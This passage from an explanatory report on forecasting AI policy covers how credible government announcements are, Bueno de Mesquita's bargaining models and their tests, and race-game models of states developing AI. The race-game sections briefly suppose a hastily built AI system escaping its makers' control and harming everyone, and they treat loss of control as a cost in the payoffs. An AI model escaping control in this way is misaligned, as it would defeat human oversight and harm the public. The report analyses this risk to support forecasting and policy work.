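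Suppose a forecaster gives an AI law a 20% chance of passing, or odds of 1 to 4, and the government then promises to pass it. If governments make this promise 90% of the time whether or not they will pass the law, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 20%. If governments that will pass the law still promise it 90% of the time, but those that won't promise it only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9. The odds become 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%.

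### Ranking a speech, a plan, a budget and a law

Ranking statements by this rule gives a different order from ranking them by authority, which depends on who is speaking. A general secretary's speech has the highest authority in China, but it can still commit the government to very little.

| Announcement | What it costs a government that doesn't mean it | How the government can still go back on it |
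|---|---|---|
| Speech | Usually little, unless the leader names an action and a date | Say something else |
| Plan target | Some embarrassment, and effort by officials who took the target seriously | Miss it, redefine it or count generously |
| Budget line | Money that it could have used elsewhere | Leave the money unspent or cut it next year |
| Law in force | Time and votes to pass it, then duties that courts and companies treat as real | Amend it or fail to enforce it |

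The order can change in particular cases. A threat in a televised speech during a crisis may commit a leader more firmly than a small budget line does. A law that only requires a minister to write a report takes almost no effort to pass.

Trump's denial that he will nationalise the AI labs ranks low under this rule, because he would be nearly as likely to deny it if he were planning a takeover as if he weren't. Admitting to the plan might cause engineers to leave and share prices to fall.

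### Election pledges and plan targets

The largest comparative study of election pledges, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries, using common definitions of a pledge and of its fulfilment. Many of the parties that entered government were highly likely to keep their pledges, and significantly more likely than parties that did not. These results count against the view, implied by the reasoning above and held by many voters, that election promises are nearly worthless.

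The type of government mattered a lot. Parties that governed alone had the best records, even without a legislative majority. Parties in coalitions did less well, as one would expect, since a coalition partner can block a pledge that the party sincerely wanted to keep. In *Party Mandates and Democracy*, their later book on the United States, Canada, Bulgaria and nine Western European countries, Naurin, Royed and Thomson report that governments act on a majority of pledges in most countries, most of the time.

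This result is consistent with the models. A party usually promises things that it and its voters both want, and even cheap talk can be honest when interests align. Voters are also better at catching broken promises than their general cynicism suggests. In a summary of the project for the American Journal of Political Science, the researchers report that people can often judge accurately whether a party kept a specific promise. That raises *q*, the chance of exposure, at least for pledges specific enough to check.

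The researchers started with parties' promises and then looked for the outcomes, which avoids the selection problem in George's 81%. A fulfilment rate shows how often action follows a pledge, but it isn't a likelihood ratio. A forecaster also needs to know how often governments take the same action without a pledge. Some pledges only commit a party to leave a popular programme alone, which it would probably have done anyway.

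A high rate also doesn't show how often governments take actions that no party pledged. A government could keep every promise in its manifesto and still seize an AI lab in its third year. All 12 countries hold competitive elections, so the result does not extend to China.

For China the nearest equivalent is the plan target. The government that sets a national target also publishes the figures on whether the country met it, and those figures draw on reports from local officials whose careers can depend on the results. This gives plan targets some force, because officials will work hard to meet them, but it also gives officials a reason to exaggerate. A target for computing capacity, for example, could lead local governments to build data centres that few customers use, or to count planned machines as working ones. Official completion rates are therefore not comparable with the results of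 the pledge study, in which outside researchers judged the outcomes. Where available, independent evidence such as electricity use or satellite images is more useful to a forecaster than the official rate.

### Cuba, September 1962

Governments make pledges publicly and want credit for keeping them. The rule matters more when a government has something to hide, as the Soviet Union did in 1962. *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962) sets out the plan that Soviet commanders had by 24 May. The first ships of the build-up arrived in late July. At the end of August an American U-2 spy plane photographed anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy publicly confirmed the missiles' presence on 4 September.

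On 11 September the Soviet government warned in a statement that an American attack on Cuba would mean war, according to Realtime1960s' *Soviets Talk War Over Cuba*, a reposted news account from that day. The statement also described the arms going to Cuba as purely defensive. It claimed that Soviet rockets were so powerful that the government had no need to look for launching sites outside its own territory.

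Eight days later the American intelligence agencies approved an estimate of what the Soviets were doing, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The analysts reasoned much as a modeller would:

1. *Goal.* Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it.
2. *Means.* Better defences and the threat of Soviet retaliation would serve that goal.
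3. *Constraint.* An offensive base might provoke the very invasion that Moscow wanted to prevent, and Soviet leaders evidently knew this.
4. *Precedent.* Long-range missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet practice and would require a far greater willingness to take risks than Moscow had yet shown.

The analysts thought a Soviet submarine base in Cuba was more likely than missiles, and neither very likely. According to Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review written in November 1962, they acknowledged in their estimate that missiles in Cuba could supplement the small Soviet force of intercontinental ones, and that defying the United States might be worth a good deal to Moscow if it could get away with it. But they judged that Soviet leaders would almost certainly expect a dangerous American reaction.

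The first Soviet missiles had probably already landed in Cuba, between 7 and 15 September. A U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October. Kennedy (1962) went on television on 22 October, quoted the Soviet assurances and told the public they were false.

Official Soviet statements and the actor model had given the same wrong answer for different reasons. The analysts don't seem to have relied on the Soviet denial. They mentioned the statement of 11 September for its effect on Castro's security, and based their view of the missiles on goals and precedents. The agreement between the two methods might have reassured someone comparing them that week, but it was weak evidence, because a government that wants to hide something will choose a story its opponent already finds plausible.

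The rule about insincere governments fits the denial well. Moscow would have called its weapons defensive whether or not they included ballistic missiles, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, explains that Khrushchev expected working missiles to deter the Americans from acting once they found out, which meant the lie carried little risk if it was exposed late enough.

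### Kent's defence and the replies to it

Sherman Kent, who ran the board that produced the estimate, defended it in a classified article, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He admits that "we came down on the wrong side" but denies that his analysts ignored evidence. The CIA's inspector general found that eight of more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba over six months could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of the eight should have caught the analysts' attention, but none of those had arrived by 19 September.

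The analysts also had good reason to distrust such reports. Lehman counted 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, all of them false or mistaken. When Senator Kenneth Keating claimed on 10 October that Cuba had six missile bases, he would not give McCone, the director of the CIA, any details. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* describes how many in Kennedy's cabinet doubted such claims because they were partisan. Keating was a Republican attacking a Democratic president shortly before an election, and would have had a motive to make the accusation whether or not it was true. The other problem with cheap talk is that a listener may sensibly ignore a warning that turns out to be true.

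Kent mainly argues that no method can reliably foresee a blunder. He writes that his analysts missed the decision because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He also claims a kind of vindication, because the Americans reacted as strongly as the analysts had expected and Khrushchev had to retreat.

That is a fair point about the consequences of the deployment, but the analysts had to predict Khrushchev's choice, which depended on what he expected the Americans to do. Smith's main criticism is that they assumed Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro, and nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone tested this assumption. They essentially treated the Soviet leader as a rational Westerner. Kent knew that an analyst should see the world through the opponent's eyes, and was rather irritated by critics who told him so, but he seems to have trusted his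 Soviet experts to do this without any formal check.

The model has a second gap. Garthoff, another historian of the episode, blames a lack of "estimative empathy" and argues that American intelligence underrated the defensive and deterrent purposes of the missiles. On this account, the analysts were right that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, but he thought nuclear missiles would do it better than anti-aircraft guns and warnings. Kent concedes that his analysts did not pursue this possibility. After the crisis he guessed that Moscow had seen American resolve weakening, whereas Smith, drawing on later scholarship, says Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared an invasion. So Kent may have had the wrong model of Khrushchev even with hindsight.

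McCone had come much closer. He cabled Washington from his honeymoon on the French Riviera that he found it hard to explain such extensive and costly defences unless they were there to hide something, perhaps ballistic missiles. In effect, he ignored the Soviet statement and treated the anti-aircraft sites as a costly signal. His argument was weaker than it looks in hindsight, because Moscow was already supplying the same kind of anti-aircraft missile to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq, which had no ballistic missiles to protect.

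Lehman identifies better clues that were available in time. Deliveries to Cuba were moving much faster than in earlier Soviet aid programmes, and Soviet crews were probably manning the new sites. In Indonesia that August, Soviet crews had taken six submarines on war patrols during the country's dispute with the Netherlands, an American ally. The Soviets had therefore begun to depart from their earlier caution a month before the analysts relied on that precedent. These facts justified a higher probability than the "highly unlikely" that Kent recalls, though they did not prove that missiles were coming.

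If we read "highly unlikely" as 5%, the estimate has a Brier score of 0.9025. A forecast of 25% would have scored 0.5625, which is still poor, but it might have persuaded officials to fly over western Cuba sooner. Kent replies that a less confident estimate would not have moved the government to urgent action, and he may be right. He also says that formal estimates had correctly predicted foreign behaviour in hundreds of cases, but he doesn't say how many they got wrong, so readers can't tell whether errors like the one on Cuba were rare.

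### Two AI laws that slipped

Governments are usually sincere when they announce AI rules, and delay is a more common problem than insincerity. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has since postponed the first date by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2028.

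The delay counts against the ranking, which puts a law in force as the strongest kind of announcement. But the EU had to pass another law to change the dates, and the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, more than eight months before the first deadline. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also running late. A forecast based only on the original Act would have been wrong, but anyone who kept reading official sources had time to revise it.

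In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Within two weeks of the party's election win, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme for Parliament, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and the government did not include an AI bill among those it listed. By the autumn of 2026 it had still not introduced one. Labour governs alone with a large majority, and governments like that usually keep their pledges. It could still pass a bill before the next election, but so far the omission of a bill in 2024 has been a better guide to what the government would do than the manifesto.

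Forecasters can therefore put most trust in a specific pledge by a party that governs alone, provided they allow for delay. They have less reason to trust a date than the policy attached to it, even when the date is in a law. Budget lines are probably more reliable than plan targets, though that judgement is based on what an insincere government would give up by adopting each, not on a count of outcomes. A denial deserves almost no weight when secrecy would help the government do what it denies.

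## How do bargaining models forecast a policy, and how accurate are they?

Bargaining models forecast what will happen when the White House, Congress and the federal agencies sincerely want different things, which a forecaster can't work out just by deciding which statements to believe. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built the best-known ones. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), he compares his original version, usually called the expected-utility model, with a more complicated successor and with a simple average.

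### Three numbers for each actor

The forecaster places the possible policies on a scale, often from 0 to 100, and lists everyone with a say in the decision. Each actor then gets three numbers. Its *position* is the policy it is currently asking for, which may differ from the one it would ideally like. Its *influence* is how far it could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Its *salience* is the priority it gives the issue. Specialists in the country or subject usually supply these numbers, and the model only calculates a forecast from them.

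Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how far the United States will go in making AI companies test their models. On a scale from 0 to 100, 0 means no mandatory testing, and 50 means that companies must test their most powerful models and report the results. At 100, no company may release such a model until a federal agency has tested and approved it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience |
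|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 20 | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Congress | 60 | 70 | 40 | 2,800 |
| Agencies | 80 | 40 | 90 | 3,600 |

The simplest forecast is the weighted mean of the positions, in which an actor counts for more if it is powerful and cares about the issue:

forecast = sum of (influence × salience × position) ÷ sum of (influence × salience)

Here that gives 576,000 ÷ 12,400, or about 46.5, which is close to mandatory self-testing. If the White House's salience increases to 90, the forecast falls to 41.3. If its position also moves from 20 to 60, the forecast rises to 64.7.

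In this example, an actor's position matters much more than its salience. A change in an actor's position moves the forecast by the size of the change multiplied by the actor's share of the total weight. With a salience of 90, the White House has 58% of the weight, so a 40-point change in its position moves the forecast by about 23 points.

An analyst has to infer that position from official sources. Trump's warnings about regulators in September 2026 might well have led an analyst to put him at 20. His softer line in November could justify a 60, or it could be talk that commits him to nothing, in which case the number should stay at 20. Most of the forecast depends on this choice, and the formula doesn't help the analyst make it.

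Some political scientists instead use the weighted median, the position with half of the total weight on either side. In the original example, this is Congress's position of 60. When the White House's salience rises to 90, the White House alone holds more than half of the weight, and the median drops to 20. A small change in the inputs can therefore move the median a long way, while the mean moves gradually.

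Neither average accounts for who can block a decision. If mandatory testing needs a new law and no requirement exists yet, a president at 20 would prefer the status quo of 0 to anything above 40. He would veto a law at 46.5, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. The weighted mean suits places where almost everyone prefers a compromise to no decision, which is often not the case in Washington.

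### When one actor challenges another

The expected-utility model takes the same three inputs but uses them to predict which actors will challenge each other. Each actor decides whether to challenge each of the others, which means demanding that it adopt the challenger's position. The rival can give in or resist. The model uses the rival's salience as the probability that it resists, because an actor that hardly cares about an issue has little reason to fight over it. If the rival resists, the more powerful side is more likely to win. Each side's power includes the support it can expect from third parties.

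For actor A considering a challenge to actor B, the value of challenging is:

*S* × [*P* × U(win) + (1 − *P*) × U(lose)] + (1 − *S*) × U(win)

*S* is B's salience on a scale from 0 to 1, *P* is A's chance of winning if B resists, and U is the value A puts on each result. The value of leaving B alone is:

*Q* × U(status quo) + (1 − *Q*) × [*T* × U(better) + (1 − *T*) × U(worse)]

*Q* is the chance that nothing changes, which Bueno de Mesquita sets at 0.5 unless he has better information. *T* is the chance that a change would help A. He assumes that actors who move without being forced drift towards the weighted median. If B is on the far side of the median from A, any drift brings B closer to A, so *T* is 1. If B is between A and the median, any drift takes B further from A, so *T* is 0. A challenges B if the first value is higher than the second.

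In the testing example, the White House is considering challenging the agencies. Congress, at 60, supports the agencies because its position is closer to theirs. Using a formula from the newer model, we can estimate *P* by multiplying each actor's weight by how strongly it prefers one side to the other, which gives the White House a 57% chance of winning. If winning is worth 1, losing 0, the status quo 0.5 and a drift in the White House's favour 0.6, then challenging is worth 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1, or about 0.61, and waiting is worth 0.55, so the White House challenges.

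The agencies have only a 43% chance of winning a fight with the White House, but they expect it to give in without a fight 40% of the time because its salience is 0.6. The expected value of a challenge is therefore 0.6 × 0.43 + 0.4, or about 0.66. This matches a familiar pattern in politics, where a small agency that cares intensely about a rule can often get its way with a president who is busy with something else.

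Each actor also estimates how its rival sees the same contest, so the model makes four calculations for every pair of actors. Actors that give way take up new positions, and the next round of bargaining starts from those positions.

### What the 2011 model adds

In the newer model, an actor can propose a compromise instead of demanding everything it wants. Its rival can accept, make a counter-proposal or try coercion, and an actor under coercion can resist or back down. Each side's choice depends partly on what it believes about the other. A *hawk* would rather coerce a rival than compromise, even at some loss to itself, while a *dove* would rather compromise. A *retaliatory* actor fights back against coercion, and a *pacific* one gives in.

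Actors begin by giving each possibility a 50% chance and update their beliefs as they watch what their rivals do. For example, if hawks try coercion 80% of the time and doves 20%, an attempt at coercion has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the target should raise the chance that it faces a hawk from 50% to 80%.

The model also needs a fourth input, *resolve*, which measures how an actor weighs reaching an agreement against holding its position. The scale runs from 0, for an actor that will accept no compromise, to 100, for one that will accept any outcome to get a deal, so a higher score confusingly means less resolve. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita calls the same input flexibility, which is a better name.

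Unless the target is going to give in to coercion, a proposal is credible only if the move it asks for, as a percentage of the range of positions, is smaller than the target's resolve score. In the testing example, the positions cover 60 points. If the agencies have a resolve score of 30, a proposal that they move from 80 to 65 is credible, because 15 points is 25% of the range, but a proposal that they move to 60 is not, because 20 points is 33%.

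In each round, every actor plays this game with every other actor twice, once from each side, which makes six games for three actors and 90 for ten. Each actor then moves to the weighted mean of the credible proposals it received. The forecast is the weighted mean of all the credible proposals in the round, smoothed by averaging it with the means from the rounds before and after. The bargaining stops when another round would leave the actors worse off on average. The complicated model uses the same kind of average as the simple formula, so the two probably give fairly similar answers at least some of the time.

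Several of these steps are practical shortcuts. Actors look only one round ahead, and Bueno de Mesquita uses rules of thumb to set the losses from conflict and decide when the model stops. He describes such rules as arbitrary and leaves others to find out how much they matter. To account for uncertainty about the inputs, he runs the model many times with slightly different numbers and reports a range that covers 95% of the results.

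The model also assumes that every actor knows everyone's position, influence, salience and resolve. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (2011) that game theory still needs some shared knowledge of this kind. The assumption is reasonable for a public argument over a testing law, but less so when one side is hiding what it wants, as the Soviet Union did in 1962.

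### Ninety percent of what?

The most quoted evidence for the expected-utility model comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who compared its forecasts with those of the specialists who had supplied its inputs. Bueno de Mesquita reports that both were on target about 90% of the time, but the model was exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the specialists. He also reports that the model proved right when the two disagreed.

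Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who also ran the experiments with game theorists and role players in *Role Play Works*, concluded from the 90% figures that the model had done no better than the experts. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the bull's-eyes, the forecasts that got the exact policy right. That is a fair reply, since such forecasts are more useful than ones that only get the direction right. But Bueno de Mesquita also concedes that the meaning of the 90% is less clear than he would like, because most of the published assessments don't explain how accuracy was measured.

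If, as reported, the model and the experts were on target equally often and the model's forecast was better whenever they disagreed, there can't have been many cases in which only one of them was on target. So most of their disagreements must have been about the exact outcome. The model's whole advantage therefore depends on what counted as a bull's-eye, which is the part of the scoring we know least about.

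Some of the model's advantage over the CIA's ordinary analyses may have come from having specialists put numbers on their knowledge, which the weighted mean also requires. In a 2007 magazine profile that the Hoover Institution republished, Feder says that those analyses were vague compared with the model's forecasts, even when they were right. A forecast given as a number on a scale can be exactly right, while a forecast that a government will probably take a harder line cannot.

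The size of the test is also uncertain. Feder speaks of "scores of issues" and says he and his colleagues made the forecasts before the events. Bueno de Mesquita reports more than 1,700 cases in one 2011 publication and more than 1,200 in another. These figures may refer to different things, since one issue can produce several forecasts. Bueno de Mesquita describes the assessments as independent. Feder did not build the model, but he used it in his own work for years and recommended it to other analysts.

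Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for showing how poorly political experts forecast, called the record impressive but objected that it lacked a baseline, which is also true of George's 81%. A weather forecaster in Phoenix, Arizona, for example, can usually be right by predicting no rain. Tetlock also wanted to see the false alarms, since anyone can predict every war by always predicting war. He suspected that averaging the experts' opinions might be just as accurate.

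Bueno de Mesquita answers the first point by listing some of the questions, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the Italian government would fall over wage indexing. The answers to these seem hard to predict. But the CIA has not declassified the dates when its analysts asked them, so outsiders can't check how likely each outcome seemed at the time.

His published forecasts are easier to judge. In 1984 he predicted that two clerics, Khamenei and Rafsanjani, would lead Iran together after Khomeini, although Khomeini had already chosen a different successor. According to the Hoover Institution profile, Iran specialists ridiculed the forecast, but five years later the two men took over. The forecast is impressive because it was specific and few people expected that outcome. The profile also credits him with telling the Pentagon in 2004 that al-Qaeda would not attack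 the United States before the presidential election. That was a much safer prediction, because such attacks are rare. The profile puts his total at more than 2,000 predictions but describes none of the roughly 200 that would have been wrong at 90% accuracy.

### A test against no change

Tetlock had suggested comparing the model with mindless rules, and one such rule is that tomorrow will be like today. Bueno de Mesquita ran this comparison himself. He gave the newer model data from 1980 on about 100 countries and had it forecast how democratic each would be in every year from 1981 to 2008, treating one round of bargaining as one year. The no-change forecast simply repeated each country's 1980 score. Mean errors, in points on a 100-point scale, were:

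| Period | Newer model | No change |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

The no-change forecast was twice as accurate as the model for the first ten years, and the model was better after that. The result for the first ten years is more relevant to forecasting what a government will do about AI in the next three. But AI policy may change faster than institutions do, so the no-change forecast might lose its advantage sooner.

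The later results are less impressive than they look. He measured influence by the size of each country's economy, which gave the United States more than twice the influence of the Soviet Union and rich democracies most of the total. With those weights, almost any method that pulls countries towards the most influential positions would have predicted that democracy would spread, as it did after the Cold War. He did not compare his model with the weighted mean, which would have shown how much the bargaining added. He compared it instead with an older statistical model and with a rule that puts every country in the middle category between autocracy and democracy. He also ran the test after the outcomes were known, using a theory from 2009 to set each country's flexibility.

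He reports that the model was wrong about only eight of 98 countries when it predicted whether their form of government would change at all by 2008. It predicted no change for 22 of the 98. In his data, 22 countries have a flexibility of zero, all of them with the highest democracy score, because his theory implies that full democracies stay as they are. If these are the same 22 countries, a forecaster could have matched these predictions without game theory by predicting that full democracies would last and every other government would change.

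### The European Union tests

The tests on European Union decisions address Tetlock's other suspicion, that averaging would do as well. *The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König, compared many models on 162 disputed issues in EU legislation. For each issue, the researchers knew the outcome and had estimates of the governments' positions and how much the issue mattered to them. Some of the contributors, including Stokman, had designed models that were being compared.

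Achen assessed the results in *Evaluating political decision-making models*, a chapter of the book. According to Bueno de Mesquita, Achen found that the weighted mean did about as well as any of the complex models, or better. The expected-utility model did much worse on these issues than it had at the CIA. Bueno de Mesquita points out that even the weighted mean uses influence and salience, which the theories behind the complex models had identified as important. This supports those models' choice of inputs, but not the rounds of challenges and proposals they add.

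In 2011 he tested his own two models on the same 162 issues and on nine others for which Thomson had supplied expert estimates of resolve. The table shows mean errors in points on the 100-point scale, with every government given equal influence. The third column covers only the issues among the 162 where the EU had no earlier policy to fall back on.

| Forecast | 9 issues | 37 issues with no fallback | All 162 issues |
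|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 8.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Expected-utility model | 21.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Weighted mean | 11.8 | 19.4 | 22.5 |
| Weighted median | 29.4 | 19.8 | 28.2 |

The newer model did best on the nine issues, but that is a very small sample. The mean errors of the newer model and the weighted mean each have a standard error of about 3 points, roughly the same as the gap between them. Comparing the two methods issue by issue could be more precise, because both forecast the same nine decisions. Bueno de Mesquita describes the newer model's median error as about 50% smaller than the weighted mean's, but it is 38% smaller by his own figures (7.7 and 12.5).

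Most of the newer model's accuracy seems to come from its estimates of resolve. Setting every actor's resolve to 50 raised its mean error on the nine issues from 8.9 to about 22, nearly twice that of the weighted mean. Resolve may be an important part of bargaining that the older models missed. But it is also easy to misjudge in hindsight, because someone who knows which government gave way will tend to remember it as flexible. A forecaster has to estimate resolve before anyone has given way, when a government that intends to compromise has good reason to sound stubborn.

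He had no estimates of resolve for the 162 issues, so he gave every government a 50. The newer model and the weighted mean then had nearly equal mean errors, 22.8 and 22.5. The newer model had a slightly lower median error, 12.7 against 14.4. Both methods were fairly close on most issues but badly wrong on some, which raised the mean. Schneider and colleagues had already reported a lower mean error of 19.5 on the same data, using a different bargaining model of their own.

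Bueno de Mesquita argues that most of these issues were a poor match for his models, which he designed for situations where actors can threaten one another. EU governments bargain constantly and can trade a vote today for a favour next year. He therefore looked separately at the 37 issues with no fallback, where he expected harder bargaining, and at 111 issues that were new rather than amendments to existing law. The newer model's mean error was 2.5 points lower than the weighted mean's on the 37 issues, but only 0.4 points lower on the 111 (23.4 against 23.8). These results fit his argument, and he had a reason for choosing these groups, but the outcomes were already public when he chose them.

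The results also seem to depend on who runs the test. A 1994 comparison, in a volume that Bueno de Mesquita edited with Stokman, favoured his model. The larger comparison in 2006 favoured other models. Schneider and colleagues found in 2010 that their own model did best, and Bueno de Mesquita found in 2011 that his new model beat the alternatives on the issues that suited it. This can happen without anyone cheating, because modellers make many small choices, such as how to measure influence or which issues to include, and naturally keep the ones that seem to work.

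American AI policy includes both kinds of bargaining. The White House, Congress and the agencies deal with one another every year and can trade favours, so a fight over a testing law resembles the EU cases. A dispute in which the Commerce Department imposes export controls on a single AI developer is closer to what Bueno de Mesquita had in mind, but his newer model still needs an estimate of how far the company and the officials would compromise. A forecaster without a reliable estimate loses little by using the weighted mean, and would do better to use the time saved to find out the White House's actual position.

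## What do race games and government archetypes predict about AI?

A race game treats each state as a single player and needs only a few payoffs, so it is quicker to build than a bargaining model, which needs several numbers for every actor. With so few payoffs, the whole forecast can depend on one of them.

Suppose two states each decide whether to race towards very powerful AI or to restrain their developers. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state, and its rival faces the same ones.

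| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 3 | 1 |
| This state races | 4 | 2 |

Root starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which racing earns a state one point more than restraint, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they could get from mutual restraint.

If an AI system built in a hurry could escape its makers' control and harm the winner too, a state racing alone might get 2.5 instead of 4. Restraint is then worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth more when *p* is above two-thirds. Changing this one payoff changes the prediction from a certain race to restraint between states that trust each other.

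Taking 1.5 off every outcome in which anyone races, including the one in which both do, leaves the two-thirds unchanged. This adjustment allows for the possibility that two careless racers are at least as dangerous as one. If the rival is going to race, the state suffers the harm whatever it does, so the danger restrains only a state that thinks its own restraint could prevent it.

### How much danger it takes to change the forecast

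In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyse a very similar game for RAND, an American research organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

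Ignoring the danger, a country that accelerates alone gains:

*g* = (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

If *g* is larger than *c*, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a *coordination game*, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, but both countries prefer mutual restraint. Under these payoffs, a country should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above *g*/*c*. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, *g* is 2, so the threshold is two-thirds for a danger of 3, as in the first example, but only one-fifth for a danger of 10.

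Countries can also revise their plans before AGI arrives, and they earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues add this in a version with many rounds. If countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when:

((1 − *r*) / *r*) × (*g* − *c*) < *C* − *F*

Here *r* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* is what each country earns per round when both go slowly, and *F* is what a lone racer earns per round. Suppose *r* is 90% and *F* is half a point higher than *C*. With *g* still at 2, restraint is stable only if the danger exceeds 6.5, compared with 2 in the single-round game. Profits earned before AGI arrives can therefore keep a race going even when both governments think the danger of AGI outweighs the prize.

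In a repeated race game, restraint is easier to sustain if countries can punish each other for speeding up, AGI is probably many rounds away, and mutual restraint leaves them better off per round than mutual racing. In Root's model, however, repetition made restraint harder to sustain.

The same reversal appears in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post whose author teaches philosophy. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. If one side builds it, the result may be "doom", a catastrophe equally bad for both. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the probability of doom exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

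The post is right that many people call the race a Prisoner's Dilemma without checking, but crossing the threshold only makes restraint possible. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good and that the two sides are evenly matched. On those assumptions, we calculate that if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 12% chance of happening, a government should pause only if it is at least 81% confident that its rival will pause too. If the chance of doom is 20%, the required confidence falls to 44%. One commenter points out that the people in charge might not weigh outcomes as a philosopher would. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing could value winning far more than the public does.

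Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification, since a government that can see its rival holding back has less reason to race. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competing firms and finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable. It also describes a "suicide region", in which competition drives firms to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so.

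### Safety, secrecy and the state that is behind

The games above let a state choose only between two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how many precautions to take. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. *Enmity* measures how bad a rival's success is for a team, from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

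Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when dropping every precaution is worth as much as the largest possible gap in capability:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, enmity and extra teams make the race more dangerous, as expected. More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they then choose a moderate level of safety. A team that knows it has fallen behind, or that a rival is just behind it, has a reason to cut corners.

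This result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. In a later model where a small lead only improves a state's chances of winning, publishing everyone's capabilities is usually safer than letting each state know only its own, except when small leads are very decisive. So before using either model to predict whether governments will share information about their AI, a forecaster needs to estimate how decisive a small lead would be.

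*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, is explicitly about states, each of which must decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until it has learned to make the technology safer. The prediction depends mainly on the *laggard*, the state that is behind. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for the lead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

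This suggests that American export controls on AI chips could raise or lower risk, depending on how far behind they keep China. China might become reckless if the controls left it slightly behind, but cautious if they left it with no hope of catching up. We can't tell from the model which position China is in today.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire through *risk compensation*, taking more risks because something has become safer. Suppose a government will deploy its most powerful system only if the chance of disaster is below 20%, and will otherwise deploy a weaker one with a 5% chance. If researchers reduce the powerful system's risk from 22% to 18%, the government switches to it, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 18%. The effect applies when states are not yet deploying the riskiest systems. A government already using the powerful system would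 become safer.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model in which rivals can avoid a race. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can hold without outside enforcement because each side prefers to keep it. When technological leadership is very valuable, however, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range.

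### Can the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

In Root's basic game, the United States and China sabotage each other and both lose growth. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in the Cold War. A state that tries to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to covertly spoil a training run or physically damage the infrastructure, and if every state expects this, none will try.

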